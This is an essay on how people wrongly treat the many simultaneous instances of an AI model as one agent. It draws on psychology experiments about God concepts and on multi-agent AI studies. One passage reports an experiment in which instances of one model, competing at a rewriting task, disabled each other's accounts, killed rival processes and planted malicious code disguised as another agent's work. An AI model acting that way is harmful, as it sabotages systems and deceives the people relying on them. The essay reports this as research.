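# How people misreason about agents that run as many simultaneous copies

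## How one AI model runs as many copies, and ways to count them

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers. Anyone who has these numbers can load them onto many computers at once, and each running copy then works on its own task with its own record of what has happened so far. One model can therefore answer many users at the same time, or run as a team of a thousand copies working on a single problem. A person, by contrast, has one body, can attend to roughly one demanding thing at a time, and remembers what happened the day before.

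Psychologists of religion have studied a related difficulty since the 1990s. People who say that God is everywhere and can do any number of things at once often follow a story as if God were in one place and had to finish one thing before starting the next. People who use, supervise or regulate AI systems may make the same mistake about those systems. That would matter because their work depends on predicting what the systems will do.

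### Model, instance and context

The *model* is the trained system, a fixed set of numbers called weights, which a company can run any number of times at once. An *instance* is one running copy, with its own task. Its *context* is the text and records it can read, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages, its own earlier replies, and any files or search results it has opened. A language model writes one token (a small piece of text) at a time, and apart from some deliberate randomness in picking each token, the output depends only on the weights and the context. Two instances of one model therefore have the same skills, the same general knowledge and much the same habits. What a user tells one instance does not reach the other unless something passes it on.

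Instances of a model in a data centre do not each have their own machine, though the word "copy" suggests they do. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper on which part of a language model system could count as a mind, describes two complications. A provider may route successive steps of one conversation to different servers, for example in New York, then Texas, then California (an example the paper takes from the philosopher David Chalmers). A single chip can also process many conversations in parallel. The instance that matters to a user is the model at work on one conversation, wherever the computation happens, which Beckmann and Butlin call a "virtual instance".

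Within one conversation, the model computes and stores a kind of index entry for each token, along with the information it points to, and looks these up when processing later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 such links feeding the prediction at token 101, from 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers reaching back to 100 earlier positions. There are no such links between conversations. A chatbot can mention a user's dog a month later because ordinary software saved a note and pasted it back into the context.

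When instances work together, everything they share beyond the weights has to travel through files, tools or messages. Documentation from the AI company Anthropic describes two arrangements in its programming tool, Claude Code. A "subagent" works in its own context and returns a result to the instance that started it, while the members of an "agent team" message one another directly and use a common task list. According to a developer's blog, alexop.dev, team members load the same project files and tools as the lead instance, but not the lead's conversation history. A user who has told the lead why an approach failed therefore cannot assume that any other member has the explanation.

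Running several instances of a model on one problem is no longer unusual. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) lists systems from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic that do this.

### A thousand instances on one proof

Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how 1,000 instances of an early version of that model wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's staff gave the team 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, the necessary definitions and 47 smaller results from an earlier proof. They made one instance the lead and the other 999 helpers. They prompted the lead to split the problem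 and hand out the parts, and the helpers to expect work from the lead and to ask if a task was unclear.

Each instance ran on its own virtual machine, with no internet connection. It had the same weights as every other instance, the prompt, the Lean software, a private branch of the code, and whatever it had read since it started. To find out what the others were working on, it had to query a shared database in which the instances claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. Once a proof compiled, the instance submitted it to the main branch of a shared code repository, where a grader checked it, and other instances could then build on it. The instances relied on the database and the repository for shared knowledge of the project, because the weights contained the mathematics and programming learned in training but no information about the project's progress.

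The run took 28.7 hours. An earlier proof had taken dozens of instances and one human researcher 11 days, and the first attempts at it failed. According to Martin, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. Having the same weights had not been enough to coordinate them. A platform fixed this by keeping a shared graph of all the statements and showing which unproved pieces were ready for someone to take.

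Here the staff set the roles in advance. In Claude Code, the lead instance can start helpers itself partway through a task, so a user who typed one request into one window may have several instances working on it.

### What the one-agent assumption contains

The *one-agent assumption* treats many running instances of a model as a single agent that is in one place and does one thing at a time. People who make this assumption usually also believe that the agent has one memory and one set of aims. These four properties go together so reliably in humans that people seldom need to separate them, but each can be true or false of a model's instances regardless of the others.

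Copies of one model can run in many places at once. The Fermat team occupied a thousand separate machines, partly because a single shared machine had run out of memory, disk or processing power at around 100 agents. Shutting down any one helper's machine would have left the others running. Copies can also work on many tasks at once. A thousand instances over 28.7 hours come to as many as 28,700 instance-hours, more than three years of work for one instance at the same pace.

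Instances can share memory to varying degrees, and a good database gives a team something like a single memory. How close it comes depends on whether the instances pass on what they know. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a direct measurement of this. The researchers distributed facts among four agents, who discussed a choice and then voted. The facts that all four held favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was given to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts, as every member would have had with one shared memory, chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups running the other models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time.

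Instances of one model get the same general dispositions from training, but each also takes its goal from its instructions, so their aims can conflict. The shared dispositions make the belief in one set of aims the most tempting of the four. In another experiment from Anthropic, three instances of one model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none of them knew at the start that the others existed. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed the competing processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. The outcome depended on the model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs finished in a truce, whereas most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

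A milder version of the problem appears when agents serve different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated four settings in which several users had to share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. Both studies show that instances with identical weights don't necessarily share a purpose, but because the experimenters supplied the conflict of interest, neither shows how often instances clash in ordinary use.

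The *independence assumption*, which treats instances as unrelated individuals whose errors and choices have no common cause, is also wrong. Anthropic had 30 agents, all running on the same model and starting at the same time, build a computer game, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing exercise that left the subject open, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic expects less uniformity outside the laboratory, where agents have different contexts and often run on different models, but still more than among people in the same situation.

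Having a second instance of a model check the same code helps less if both instances tend to miss the same faults. Suppose each instance overlooks a certain kind of software fault with probability p = 0.1. If the oversights of two instances are independent, both miss the fault with probability p² = 0.01. If their oversights have correlation ρ, the probability is p² + ρp(1 − p). At ρ = 0.6 (a number invented for the example), this is 0.064. At ρ = 1 it is 0.1, the same as for one instance, so the second check adds nothing.

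The same person can make both mistakes. They might expect a new conversation to contain what they said in the last one, and then count the same answer from three fresh conversations as three opinions.

### Candidate answers to "how many agents are there?"

Pando, a stand of quaking aspen in Utah, has around 47,000 genetically identical trunks growing from one root system. Writers on AI identity have found it a useful comparison because there is no good answer to how many organisms it "really" is. The useful count depends on the purpose. Someone felling a tree should count trunks, since cutting one leaves the rest standing, but someone worried about a disease that Pando's genotype can't resist should count it as one organism, since every trunk is susceptible.

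For AI systems, the list of candidates is longer. *This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) reports six that Douglas and colleagues set out earlier that year: the weights, the single instance, a collective of instances, a lineage of successive models, a character, and a model together with the software around it. These give very different answers for the Fermat job.

Counting by instance, or by conversation, gives 1,000. This is the natural count for questions about what an agent had read or done, and so for most questions about who could have known something. Beckmann and Butlin also think the virtual instance is the strongest of the established candidates for being a mind, if anything in a language model is one. But some services switch a conversation from one model to another halfway through, so Chalmers prefers to count the whole thread of conversation as one. Long projects also make the count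 ambiguous. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini used 16 agents to write a program that translates other programs into machine code, and they took nearly 2,000 sessions to finish it, so both 16 and nearly 2,000 are reasonable counts of the Claudes that wrote it.

The Fermat team was one model if we count sets of weights. That count is the right one for someone who wants to know whether a flaw from training will appear in every copy, or what retraining would change. Product names are a poor guide to it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, and that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology so that the company can offer it to everyone. A researcher studying what the model learned would count them as one, while an official worried about misuse would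 count them as two because of the safeguards.

A count by family also includes successive versions, such as Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. It suits questions that span years, such as whether a developer's models are becoming more reliable, but is nearly useless for working out what happened in a particular incident.

One could also count by persona, the recognisable character that turns up across conversations. Many users feel that they can recognise a paragraph as "so Claude". Loi argues that if this ability holds up in blinded trials, which Loi proposes but nobody has yet run, users may be picking up on a real and stable pattern of behaviour. But recognising a pattern doesn't show that the same individual produced it. An experienced listener can hear David Gilmour's style in an unfamiliar guitar solo even if the player is an imitator. The persona is therefore useful for predicting tone and manner,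 and perhaps for understanding why people become attached to AI companions, but it is a poor way to count individuals. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), which looks for the organisation that might make an AI system matter morally, allows that two systems can have the same "functional self" and still be separate candidates for having a welfare of their own.

Finally, one can count the whole team and its software as a single system, including the instances, database, repository, gateway and the 19 automatic reminders to the lead about how much time was left. Counting the weights also gives a total of one, but of a different thing. The whole system is probably the best unit available for estimating what can be accomplished, given that the earlier effort failed until someone changed the software the agents used to coordinate.

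Douglas and colleagues gave models descriptions of themselves based on the different boundaries, and found that changing the boundary could shift a model's behaviour as much as changing its goals. The way a model described its own nature also shifted with the assumptions of whoever was talking to it, even when the conversation was about something else. They found some evidence that models prefer coherent identities, but a later test complicates this. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* added logical contradictions to the same identities, offered those versions as options too, and found that they can also be stable. As Loi points out, a model's readiness to adopt a boundary does not make that boundary the true one. The experiments still matter in practice, because the count a developer writes into a model's instructions may change what the model does.

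A more sceptical view is that there is no stable agent to count. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, hold that an observer should be able to tell an agent apart from its surroundings and from other agents, that the agent should keep its identity both within a session and across sessions, and that its descriptions and actions should not contradict each other. They argue that agents that run on language models have trouble meeting each of these conditions because of how the models work. A language model keeps no record between calls and deals with the world only through text. It can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and a slight change of wording may alter the answer a great deal. Memory and tools help, they argue, but do not solve the problem.

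The argument is strongest between sessions, where continuity does depend on notes that software puts back. It looks weaker within a single conversation. The philosopher Jonathan Birch makes a similar argument, and thinks that little more than the transcript connects one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin answer him by pointing to the tens of thousands of internal links described above. The point about randomness is also hard to reconcile with 18 out of 30 agents choosing the same branch name. Sampling may vary the phrasing much more than the choices. Even someone who accepts the whole argument still has to decide how many processes to switch off in an emergency.

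### How a count can be wrong when no count is right

People can be wrong about the number even if each of these counts is useful for something, because using a count for a particular purpose commits them to predictions that can fail.

Suppose a manager tells one instance on Monday that a supplier has gone bankrupt, and on Tuesday an instance in a fresh conversation, with no memory feature, places an order with that supplier. If the manager expected the second instance to know about the bankruptcy, the manager was counting by weights, which gives a false prediction here. The same count would have worked well for predicting that both instances would misread the same ambiguous clause in a contract. Or suppose an engineer stops a misbehaving instance and considers the incident closed while forty others carry on with the same instructions. We can recognize the engineer's mistake from what the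 engineer was trying to do and what the instances went on doing, without a theory of AI identity.

This test also prevents unfair accusations of error. "Claude told me" and "the AI is working on it" are singular, but so is "the bank turned me down", and nobody takes that as evidence that the speaker thinks a bank is a person. A way of talking is an error only when it comes with a false expectation. To show such an error, an experimenter has to fix the purpose of the count first, and then find people predicting things that do not happen. It is not enough to show that someone's count differs from the one the experimenter prefers.

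The hypothesis is that even when people know an AI model runs as many instances, they still predict and judge as if it were a single agent in one place with one task, one memory and one set of aims. Much of what makes this plausible comes from studies that asked people about gods, robots and duplicated human beings. Nobody appears to have tested it directly on the people who oversee AI systems or write the rules for them.

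## Story experiments with God and an imaginary supercomputer

The studies of gods belong to the cognitive science of religion, which Greenway and Barrett, in *Theology and the Cognitive Science of Religion*, define as the study of how mental processes influence the formation and spread of religious concepts. Barrett and Keil (1996), in *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, wanted to know whether people who describe God as free of human limits also picture God that way when they follow a story. They suspected that a direct question would only bring out a person's theology, since a student might find it childish to admit to picturing God as a sort of enormous person. So they told people stories and studied the mistakes people made in remembering them. This works because listeners fill gaps in a story with what they already believe, and often later remember these additions as part of the story.

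### The boy in the river

In one story, a boy swimming alone in a fast river catches his leg between two rocks. He thinks he will drown, and he prays. When he begins, God is busy with someone else's prayer far away, but "before long" God pushes one of the rocks and the boy gets free. The listeners then had to say whether the story included the statement "God had just finished answering another prayer when God helped the boy."

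The story doesn't say whether God finished answering the first prayer, broke it off, or answered both at once. But a listener who pictures God doing one thing at a time has to assume that God finished or stopped answering the first prayer before the rescue, and may remember hearing this in the story.

Barrett and Keil wrote eight stories of about 100 words each and played them to listeners from a cassette. After each story, the listeners answered three questions unrelated to the purpose of the study, such as whether the author was over 30, which gave them time to forget the exact words. They then heard a series of statements and had about two seconds after each to circle "yes" if it had been in the story or "no" if it had not. Of the 66 statements in total, 44 were "base items" about plain facts, such as whether a boy was swimming alone, and the right answer was "yes" for 21 of them. The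 other 22 were "God items", for which the right answer was always "no" because each gave God a human limit that the story had not mentioned, such as having to move from place to place, needing the senses to find something out, attending to only one thing, or being unable to hear two birds over the noise of a jet.

Barrett and Keil divided 52 students, aged 17 to 28, among three versions of the task. Hodge (2018), in *Sorting through, and sorting out, anthropomorphism in CSR*, describes the students as American Christians, but they also included Jews, Hindus, Buddhists, Bahá'ís and many atheists and agnostics. Barrett and Keil saw no obvious difference between believers and non-believers, though the groups were too small and mixed for a proper comparison. Following a story about a character called God seems enough to produce the error, whether or not the listener believes in God.

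Eighteen of the students who heard the God stories also filled in a questionnaire about God's properties, on the assumption that God exists. Seventeen of them (94.4 per cent) said that God can do several mental activities at once. Of the sixteen who answered a question about where God is, twelve chose "everywhere" and none chose "at one place at a time". But on the stories, the students got only 38.8 per cent of the God items right, compared with 86.2 per cent of the base items.

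Forgetting can't explain a figure that low. Someone who remembered nothing and guessed would get about half of the yes/no items right, but the top of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the God items was 47.9 per cent. Students' scores on the base items also barely correlated with their scores on the God items (0.092), though they would be expected to correlate if the God items were just harder questions of the same kind.

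A habit of answering "yes" when in doubt is a more serious worry, because it would produce errors on every God item. The base items limit how much a general habit could explain. The correct answer to 23 of them was also "no". Even if every base error had been a false "yes", the students would have wrongly answered "yes" on about 26 per cent of those 23 items, compared with 61 per cent of the God items.

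A student who wrongly says "yes" to the river item has added a limit that the story did not contain. This does not contradict the questionnaire, because a God who can answer a thousand prayers at once can also answer two of them in turn. Barrett and Keil accept this, and count such an answer only as evidence of how the student was picturing God at the time.

### A computer in many places at once

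The second version of the task matters most for AI. Barrett and Keil replaced God in the same stories with "Uncomp", a supercomputer that the United Nations has built by the year 4093 to keep the peace and do good in the world. Characters who had prayed to God now called to Uncomp. In the story where God had been helping an angel with a crossword puzzle, Uncomp helped a UN delegate instead.

Fifteen students listened twice to a description of Uncomp, an imaginary supercomputer. It consists of pairs of microscopic disks covering every square centimetre of the earth. One disk in each pair senses what is going on, including the electrical activity of people's brains, and the other can move things without touching them. The disks do not move. Uncomp has no central processor, so it "is not anywhere in particular", and it can carry out many different functions in many places at the same time. The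 students then took a seven-question multiple-choice quiz on the description. Fourteen answered every question correctly, and the experimenter gave the other student the correct answer to the one question they missed.

The participants then listened to the stories and answered 49.1 per cent of the Uncomp items correctly. They had been paying attention, since they got 81.5 per cent of the base items right. Some remembered Uncomp moving, minutes after they had correctly answered that it cannot move.

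It is tempting to conclude that they had turned Uncomp into a person. But 49.1 per cent is also what guessing gives on yes/no questions, and a little arithmetic shows how much this leaves open. Suppose that a share *t* of the answers came from picturing Uncomp as a person, which always leads to a wrong "yes", and a share *d* came from applying the description, which always leads to a right "no". The rest were guesses, half of them right. The guesses add equally to the right and the wrong answers, so they drop out when we subtract one from the other:

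error rate − accuracy = *t* − *d*

For Uncomp the difference is 50.9 − 49.1, or 1.8 percentage points. The students may have pictured a person half the time and applied the description the other half. They may instead have guessed on nearly everything, with a person template (the default expectations people have of a person, such as one body and limited attention) producing fewer than 2 per cent of their answers. Either would give the same total. For God the difference is 61.2 − 38.8, or 22.4 points, so something other than guessing pushed at least 22 per cent of the answers towards "yes".

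Accuracy on each item would help show whether people were guessing or picturing a person. People who guess get every item right about half the time, whereas people who picture a person should get certain items wrong almost every time. Barrett and Keil give only the average for Uncomp. The average does show that the students knew the facts about Uncomp well enough to pass a quiz but made little use of them a few minutes later.

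Barrett and Keil used Uncomp to test whether the language of the stories was enough to make people attribute human limits to an agent. If it was, the students should have done as badly with a computer they had never heard of as with God. Instead, they did better with Uncomp on 15 of the 20 items the two versions shared, worse on four, and equally well on one. (Two items about location were dropped because the description had already placed Uncomp everywhere.) Barrett and Keil offer three explanations for the remaining errors. The students' idea of Uncomp may have been so new that the stories reshaped it. It may have been too complicated to apply quickly, so they fell back on something easier. Or they may have found the cover story hard to believe, since even a powerful computer is a physical thing. Barrett and Keil think the second explanation is more likely than the first, but the experiment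 could not distinguish between them.

Uncomp is the agent in these experiments most like a widely used AI model, but the resemblance is only partial. It acts in many places and on many tasks at once, as a model's instances do. But its disks are all in constant contact, and a single program for ethics runs across the whole network. Uncomp therefore has one memory and one set of aims, and a student who counted it as one agent would be right. The stories test the assumptions that an agent is in one place and that it does one thing at a time, which are two parts of the one-agent assumption. They include no case like that of the manager who tells one instance about a bankrupt supplier and expects another to know.

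The students had also known about Uncomp for only a few minutes, while many people have now used chatbots for years. Long experience might correct the picture, but it might also strengthen it, because each conversation with a chatbot looks like a conversation with one partner.

### Reminders beforehand and descriptions alongside

The third group of 15 spent ten minutes writing about what God can do before hearing the God stories. One of the questions was whether God could prevent a flood, work on a crossword puzzle and listen to 1,000 people's prayers at the same time. This seems about as strong a hint as one could give without revealing the experiment's purpose. Accuracy on the God items rose from 38.8 to 47.3 per cent. The improvement was statistically significant, but more than half of the answers were still wrong.

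Individual scores varied widely around the average. One student, who wrote "I wouldn't limit God to our 5 senses" and went on to think the question through, got 90.9 per cent of the God items right. Another, for whom such issues had "never been foremost", got 54.5 per cent, and a third, who answered by pointing back to an earlier answer, got 27.3 per cent. Barrett and Keil picked these three as illustrations, so the cases don't prove anything about why people differ, but they fit the idea that a reminder mainly helps people who already have a worked-out view.

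In all of these versions, the students listened to the stories and answered in a hurry, so faulty memory might have caused their errors. Barrett and Keil therefore gave 81 new students, in five groups of about 16, the stories and statements in print. They could take as long as they liked, look back at the story before answering, and change their answers. The "adjusted" scores below are each student's accuracy on the God items divided by their accuracy on the base items. A student who got 40 per cent of the God items and 80 per cent of the base items right would score 50 per cent.

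| Main character | What the students had besides the stories | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Superman | Nothing | 46.1% |
| God | An instruction to think of God as "radically different from a human" | 55.9% |
| God | Nothing | 62.2% |
| God | A questionnaire about God's properties, completed first | 76.6% |
| Mog, Beebo and Swek (invented beings) | Written descriptions, available throughout | 92.5% |

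The group with the invented beings did significantly better than each of the others. The group with the questionnaire significantly outperformed only the Superman group, and the remaining differences could have been due to chance. Some students were told to think of God as radically unlike a human being, but not in what way. They scored slightly lower than students who weren't told this, though the difference was not detectable statistically.

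Guessing is a less natural explanation here, because the story was on the page and students could check whether it mentioned God finishing the first prayer. Many evidently read the story and judged that it did.

This almost stopped with Mog, Beebo and Swek. Before the adjustment, that group got 85.6 per cent of the items about the beings right, compared with 92.6 per cent of the base items. The descriptions covered just the properties the test was about. Mog, for instance, has no location, perceives everything, and can pay attention to any number of things without them competing for its attention. A student checking a statement against the description could find the answer more or less written there.

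Barrett and Keil did not isolate how much of the improvement came from being able to consult the description during the task. The Uncomp group had also received a full description, but they heard it before the task, listened to the stories instead of reading them, and had two seconds for each answer. The group with the questionnaire agreed, on average, with 80 per cent of the same properties when presented as statements about God. They could use their ratings during the task, but still scored 16 points lower than the group with the invented beings. How strongly a student agreed with the properties did not predict the student's score (correlation 0.131).

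A cleaner experiment would give everyone the Uncomp stories in print and let only half of them keep the description in front of them. Judging by the existing results, that half would probably do better. If so, people who review the work of AI systems could apply the lesson fairly easily. A one-page note on what instances do and don't share, placed beside the record under review, might help more than a training course with a quiz at the end. Nobody appears to have tried this with reviewers. Barrett and Keil warn against concluding that training makes such reasoning easy, since their readers had plenty of time to correct a first impression.

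### What people added in their own words

In both the listening and the reading tasks, students judged whether a statement describing a human limit had been in the story, and the statement itself might have planted the idea. In a third study, Barrett and Keil left out these statements and had thirteen students read four of the stories and rewrite each one in their own words. The students could add or drop details as long as they kept the meaning.

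Most of the 52 versions stayed close to the original. But 26 added a human limit to God, while two added a detail that made God's unlimited nature clearer and four got some other fact wrong. Twelve of the 13 students added a human limit at least once. In the original story about the two birds beside an airport, the noise of a jet keeps the birds from hearing each other. Several students wrote that God could not hear them either. One student turned God into a homeless man in one story and the president of a large corporation in another.

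A habit of answering "yes" can't explain this result, which also makes it hard to dismiss the earlier results as an effect of the questions. The stories themselves could still have influenced the results, since the students were rewriting the same texts. One student wrote that the story about the boy in the river suggests "God cannot listen to more than one prayer at a time". According to this student, God gets to each prayer eventually, much as Santa Claus delivers toys to every house in one night. The student seems to be reporting what the story implies, which is not quite the same as describing their own idea of God.

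### Is the error in the people or in the stories?

Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in god concepts*, takes that remark as a clue to the whole series of experiments. The sentence about the boy begins "Though God was answering another prayer in another part of the world". "Though" signals that the first fact is a reason not to expect the second. Answering a distant prayer is a reason not to expect quick help for the boy only if God has to travel or, one might add, finish one job before starting the next. "Before long" strengthens the impression of a delay more than "three minutes later" would have. On Westh's reading, the students who concluded that God had been busy understood the sentence correctly.

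The other stories contain similar hints. In the crossword story, God helps a woman find her way out of a forest and *then* helps the angel finish the puzzle. In the airport story, God listens to the jet until its engines stop, and then "finished listening to the birds". The verbs also matter. Keil himself found that children who hear that "the Wug is asleep" infer at once that a Wug is the sort of thing that could be hungry. Adults who read that God watched, listened and enjoyed a smell may make the same kind of inference about God.

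Barrett and Keil anticipated this kind of objection. Their best answer is that nearly the same sentences produced fewer errors when the main character was Uncomp instead of God. They also point out that reminding the students beforehand made a difference, which it should not have done if the stories alone produced the error. And the group with the invented beings shows that people don't have to read the stories in the human way.

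Westh replies that these answers defeat only an extreme version of the objection, in which the reader's own ideas have no effect. A weaker version fits all of the results: the wording strongly influences readers, but what they have just been told influences them in the opposite direction. This version predicts that a reminder will help somewhat and that having a full description at hand will help a great deal. It would also explain why the questionnaire worked less well than the descriptions, since a question about whether God has limits is a weaker hint than a direct statement that Mog has none. Barrett and Keil attribute that difference to the students' own human-like idea of God.

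I don't think the experiments can settle how much of the error comes from the wording.

The Uncomp comparison shows that wording does not explain the whole effect, but the gap between Uncomp and God was only about ten percentage points, in groups of 15. A direct test would compare each original story with a version without the hints. Westh proposes this in a footnote and predicts that people would add noticeably fewer human limits to the second version, but still some, because storytelling itself invites us to imagine someone doing one thing after another. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, although Westh first posted the criticism online in December 2006. Later experimenters avoided the problem by replacing the stories with single statements that people judged true or false.

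If Westh is right, the error still matters for AI, but the remedy changes. People often learn what an AI system has done from a narrative, such as a news story or an incident report. Someone who reads "While it was processing a refund, the model also deleted the customer's records" may imagine one distracted clerk, even if separate instances did the two things and neither had information about the other. The writer could prevent that by saying which instance did what.

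### Hindu gods and "theological correctness"

In *Cognitive constraints on the Hindu concepts of the divine* (1998), Barrett used the same method in northern India, where Hindu residents answered a questionnaire about Brahman, Shiva, Vishnu or Krishna and did a story task. Again, the god described in the questionnaire answers differed strikingly from the god in the story responses. According to Westh, the participants had the stories in front of them and worked at their own pace, so haste was not the cause. The result makes it unlikely that the gap is limited to American students or to the God of the Bible. The study can't rule out the objection about wording, because it used the same method.

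In a later study, *Relations between Gauḍīya Vaiṣṇava Devotional Practices and Implicit and Explicit Anthropomorphic Reasoning*, Chilcott gave a story task to 184 devotees of Krishna in West Bengal, India. The more active devotees gave Krishna slightly fewer human limits than the less active ones did (a standardised coefficient of 0.16). Chilcott had expected the opposite, since their tradition encourages a personal relationship with the god. Education and age predicted the answers better than practice did. Chilcott suggests that the tradition's teaching may explain the result, because it stresses how Krishna differs from humans. If so, long familiarity with a non-human agent need not make people treat it as more human, as long as they are regularly reminded of how it differs. But Chilcott found only a correlation, and people who think of Krishna in less human terms may practise more.

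Barrett named the general pattern in *Theological Correctness* (1999). The paper proposes that people have several versions of the same concept, from simple and concrete to complex and abstract, and that which one they use depends on the task. When they need quick and precise conclusions, they use a basic version that consists mostly of intuition. When they have time to reflect, they can use a version that departs from intuition. The name plays on "political correctness", and Philosophy Talk's *Theological Correctness Part I* develops the comparison with a schoolteacher who sincerely says that no race of pupils is more prone to mischief, but suspects pupils of colour first when something goes missing. A believer can likewise be sincere in professing one idea of God while a different idea governs much of what they do.

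Barrett and Keil also consider a less charitable possibility, that some people can use the right words for the official concept but have no picture behind those words to reason with. Someone with two working concepts of an AI model needs a reminder at the right moment, whereas someone who has only learned to say "it runs as many instances" needs a better explanation. The Uncomp quiz could not distinguish these two groups, because people can easily answer a multiple-choice question about a description from the words alone.

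Pascal Boyer, an anthropologist, attributed the switch between concepts to "cognitive pressure", meaning that a task that requires fast access to a concept brings out the human-like version. Westh doubts this for two reasons. Students in the reading experiment had all the time they wanted, yet their scores with God did not improve significantly. Also, four-year-olds can follow a story, while abstract theology takes years to learn, so it is odd to treat the story as the harder task. The second reason seems stronger. Students who read the God stories scored 62.2 per cent after adjustment, compared with 45.1 per cent for those who heard them, and in groups of this size a 17-point difference can be real without reaching significance. Extra time may well help, even if it isn't enough on its own.

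### Why people might fall back on a person

Stewart Guthrie, also an anthropologist, held that people treat anything new or ambiguous as human until the evidence tells against it. Such a bias might have evolved because mistaking a boulder for a bear is much less dangerous than mistaking a bear for a boulder, and for most of our history other people have mattered to us at least as much as bears. Barrett and Keil found this idea useful for explaining why the students had more trouble with God than with Mog. They reasoned that God is so mysterious that people have little firm evidence to overcome the bias, whereas the students had a written description of Mog's properties. They added that Guthrie's main premise, that people have this general bias, still needed experimental support.

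Boyer's own theory starts from the kinds of thing people recognise, such as persons, animals and objects, and what people expect of each. He argues that a religious idea spreads well if it breaks a few of these expectations, which makes it memorable, and fits the rest, which makes it easy to reason with. A ghost, for example, is a person who can pass through walls, but we can predict most of its behaviour from what we know about people. Barrett and Keil suggest that the God of the stories is a person of this sort, who perceives things from an enormous distance and moves very quickly.

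The student who mentioned Santa Claus had this picture in mind. Santa visits one house at a time and finishes by morning because he is so fast. Someone might think of an AI model the same way, as a single, very fast worker. That person would not be surprised that the model had answered a million questions in an hour, but might still expect the work to stop when one conversation ended.

Guthrie and Boyer would both attribute the errors to what people expect of other people. But Westh points out that several of the limits in the test are not specifically human. Animals and ordinary objects also move, are in a particular place and do one task at a time. Barrett and Keil partly concede this when they suggest that the error has two sources, an intuitive physics in which a thing is in one place and moves along a continuous path, and an intuitive psychology in which a mind attends to one thing at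 a time. Someone who assumes that an AI model must be in one building may therefore be thinking of it as a machine, whereas assuming that it can't attend to one user while it is busy with another is better evidence that they are thinking of a person.

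## Whether people accept one being in several places

In *The Embodied God*, Barlev, Mermelstein and colleagues (2019) dropped the stories to avoid the wording problem Westh raised. They instead asked Christians whether single statements about God were true, and timed the answers.

### Four statements about one doctrine

Barlev and colleagues wrote 52 statements in sets of four, which they call quartets. Each quartet deals with one common Christian doctrine. This one is about omnipresence, the doctrine that God is everywhere at the same time:

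| Statement | Answer if God were like a person | Answer in Christian doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| God is able to be at my church and at other churches | True | True |
| God is never at my church nor is He at other churches | False | False |
| God is at my church when He is not at other churches | True | False |
| God is at all times at my church and at other churches | False | True |

The top two statements are "consistent", because doctrine and ordinary expectations about people lead to the same answer, and the bottom two are "inconsistent", because the answers differ. Participants had to answer according to theology, as accurately and as quickly as they could. If they think only of the doctrine, they should find all four about equally easy, since the statements are similar in length and structure. If expectations about people also affect their answers, the inconsistent statements should take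 longer and produce more mistakes. A habit of answering "true" can't cause this difference, because each pair has one true statement and one false one.

Other quartets were about God's mind. For example, the statement "God has beliefs that are false" fits what we expect of a person but contradicts the doctrine that God is never mistaken.

In the first experiment, 127 Christians did the task online. They were slower and less accurate on the inconsistent statements about both God's mind and God's physical presence. The delay was more than twice as long for the physical statements, but accuracy fell by about the same amount for both.

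The second experiment repeated the task with 19 students in Hawaii, under a plan registered in advance. They got 94.9 per cent of the consistent physical statements right and 90.0 per cent of the inconsistent ones. For statements about God's mind, the figures were 96.5 and 87.9 per cent. The group was small, and the plan had called for 22 students, but the larger experiments had results in the same direction.

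The third experiment divided 219 people among versions about God, the Holy Spirit and Jesus. All three versions made people slower and less accurate. People did not find the Holy Spirit easier to picture without a body or a location, although earlier research had suggested that Christians think of it as the least like a person of the three.

The fourth experiment tested whether the inconsistent statements caused trouble only because they were awkwardly worded. It gave 69 churchgoers a version with "my priest" in place of "God" in 36 of the statements. "My priest is at my church when he is not at other churches" is true and conflicts with no doctrine, but it is as awkward as the original. People were no slower on these awkward sentences than on the statements paired with them. On the physical statements, they were slightly more accurate on the awkward sentences, the reverse of the usual pattern.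 The same people still showed the usual errors and delays on the 16 statements that mentioned God.

### Interference without replacement

The students in Hawaii got nine out of ten of the inconsistent physical statements right, making about five more mistakes per hundred than on the matched statements. Someone who could think of God only as a man in one place would have got nearly all of the inconsistent statements wrong, so the students must have answered according to doctrine most of the time. Their intuition about people slowed their answers and occasionally led to a wrong one. Barlev and colleagues describe this as two ideas of God that coexist and interfere with each other, and they note that some participants showed no sign of interference.

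The five points reflect more than the belief that a being must be in one place. The physical statements also cover whether God can occupy the space inside a boulder, and the scoring counts "yes" as correct. A Christian who believes God has no physical existence might sensibly answer "no". Barlev and colleagues had met a similar problem in earlier work, where many participants rejected "God can sometimes see what I'm doing", apparently because they took "sometimes" to mean "only sometimes".

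These experiments used no stories, so they answer the objection that the human-like God exists only in the wording of Barrett and Keil's stories. They don't show how many of the errors in the story experiments came from that wording. In the listening task, accuracy was 47 points lower on the items about God than on plain facts, compared with about five points lower here. The difference between those gaps doesn't tell us much, because the listening task asked what a story had contained, while these experiments asked directly for the doctrine. But we should expect a larger gap in the listening task if stories cause many errors themselves, or if people think of the doctrine only when asked about it directly.

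Asking people directly whether an AI model can run in many places at once would reveal little about how they will reason later, as with the quiz about Uncomp. A better test would measure whether they are slower or less accurate on statements where a fact about the model conflicts with what they expect of a person.
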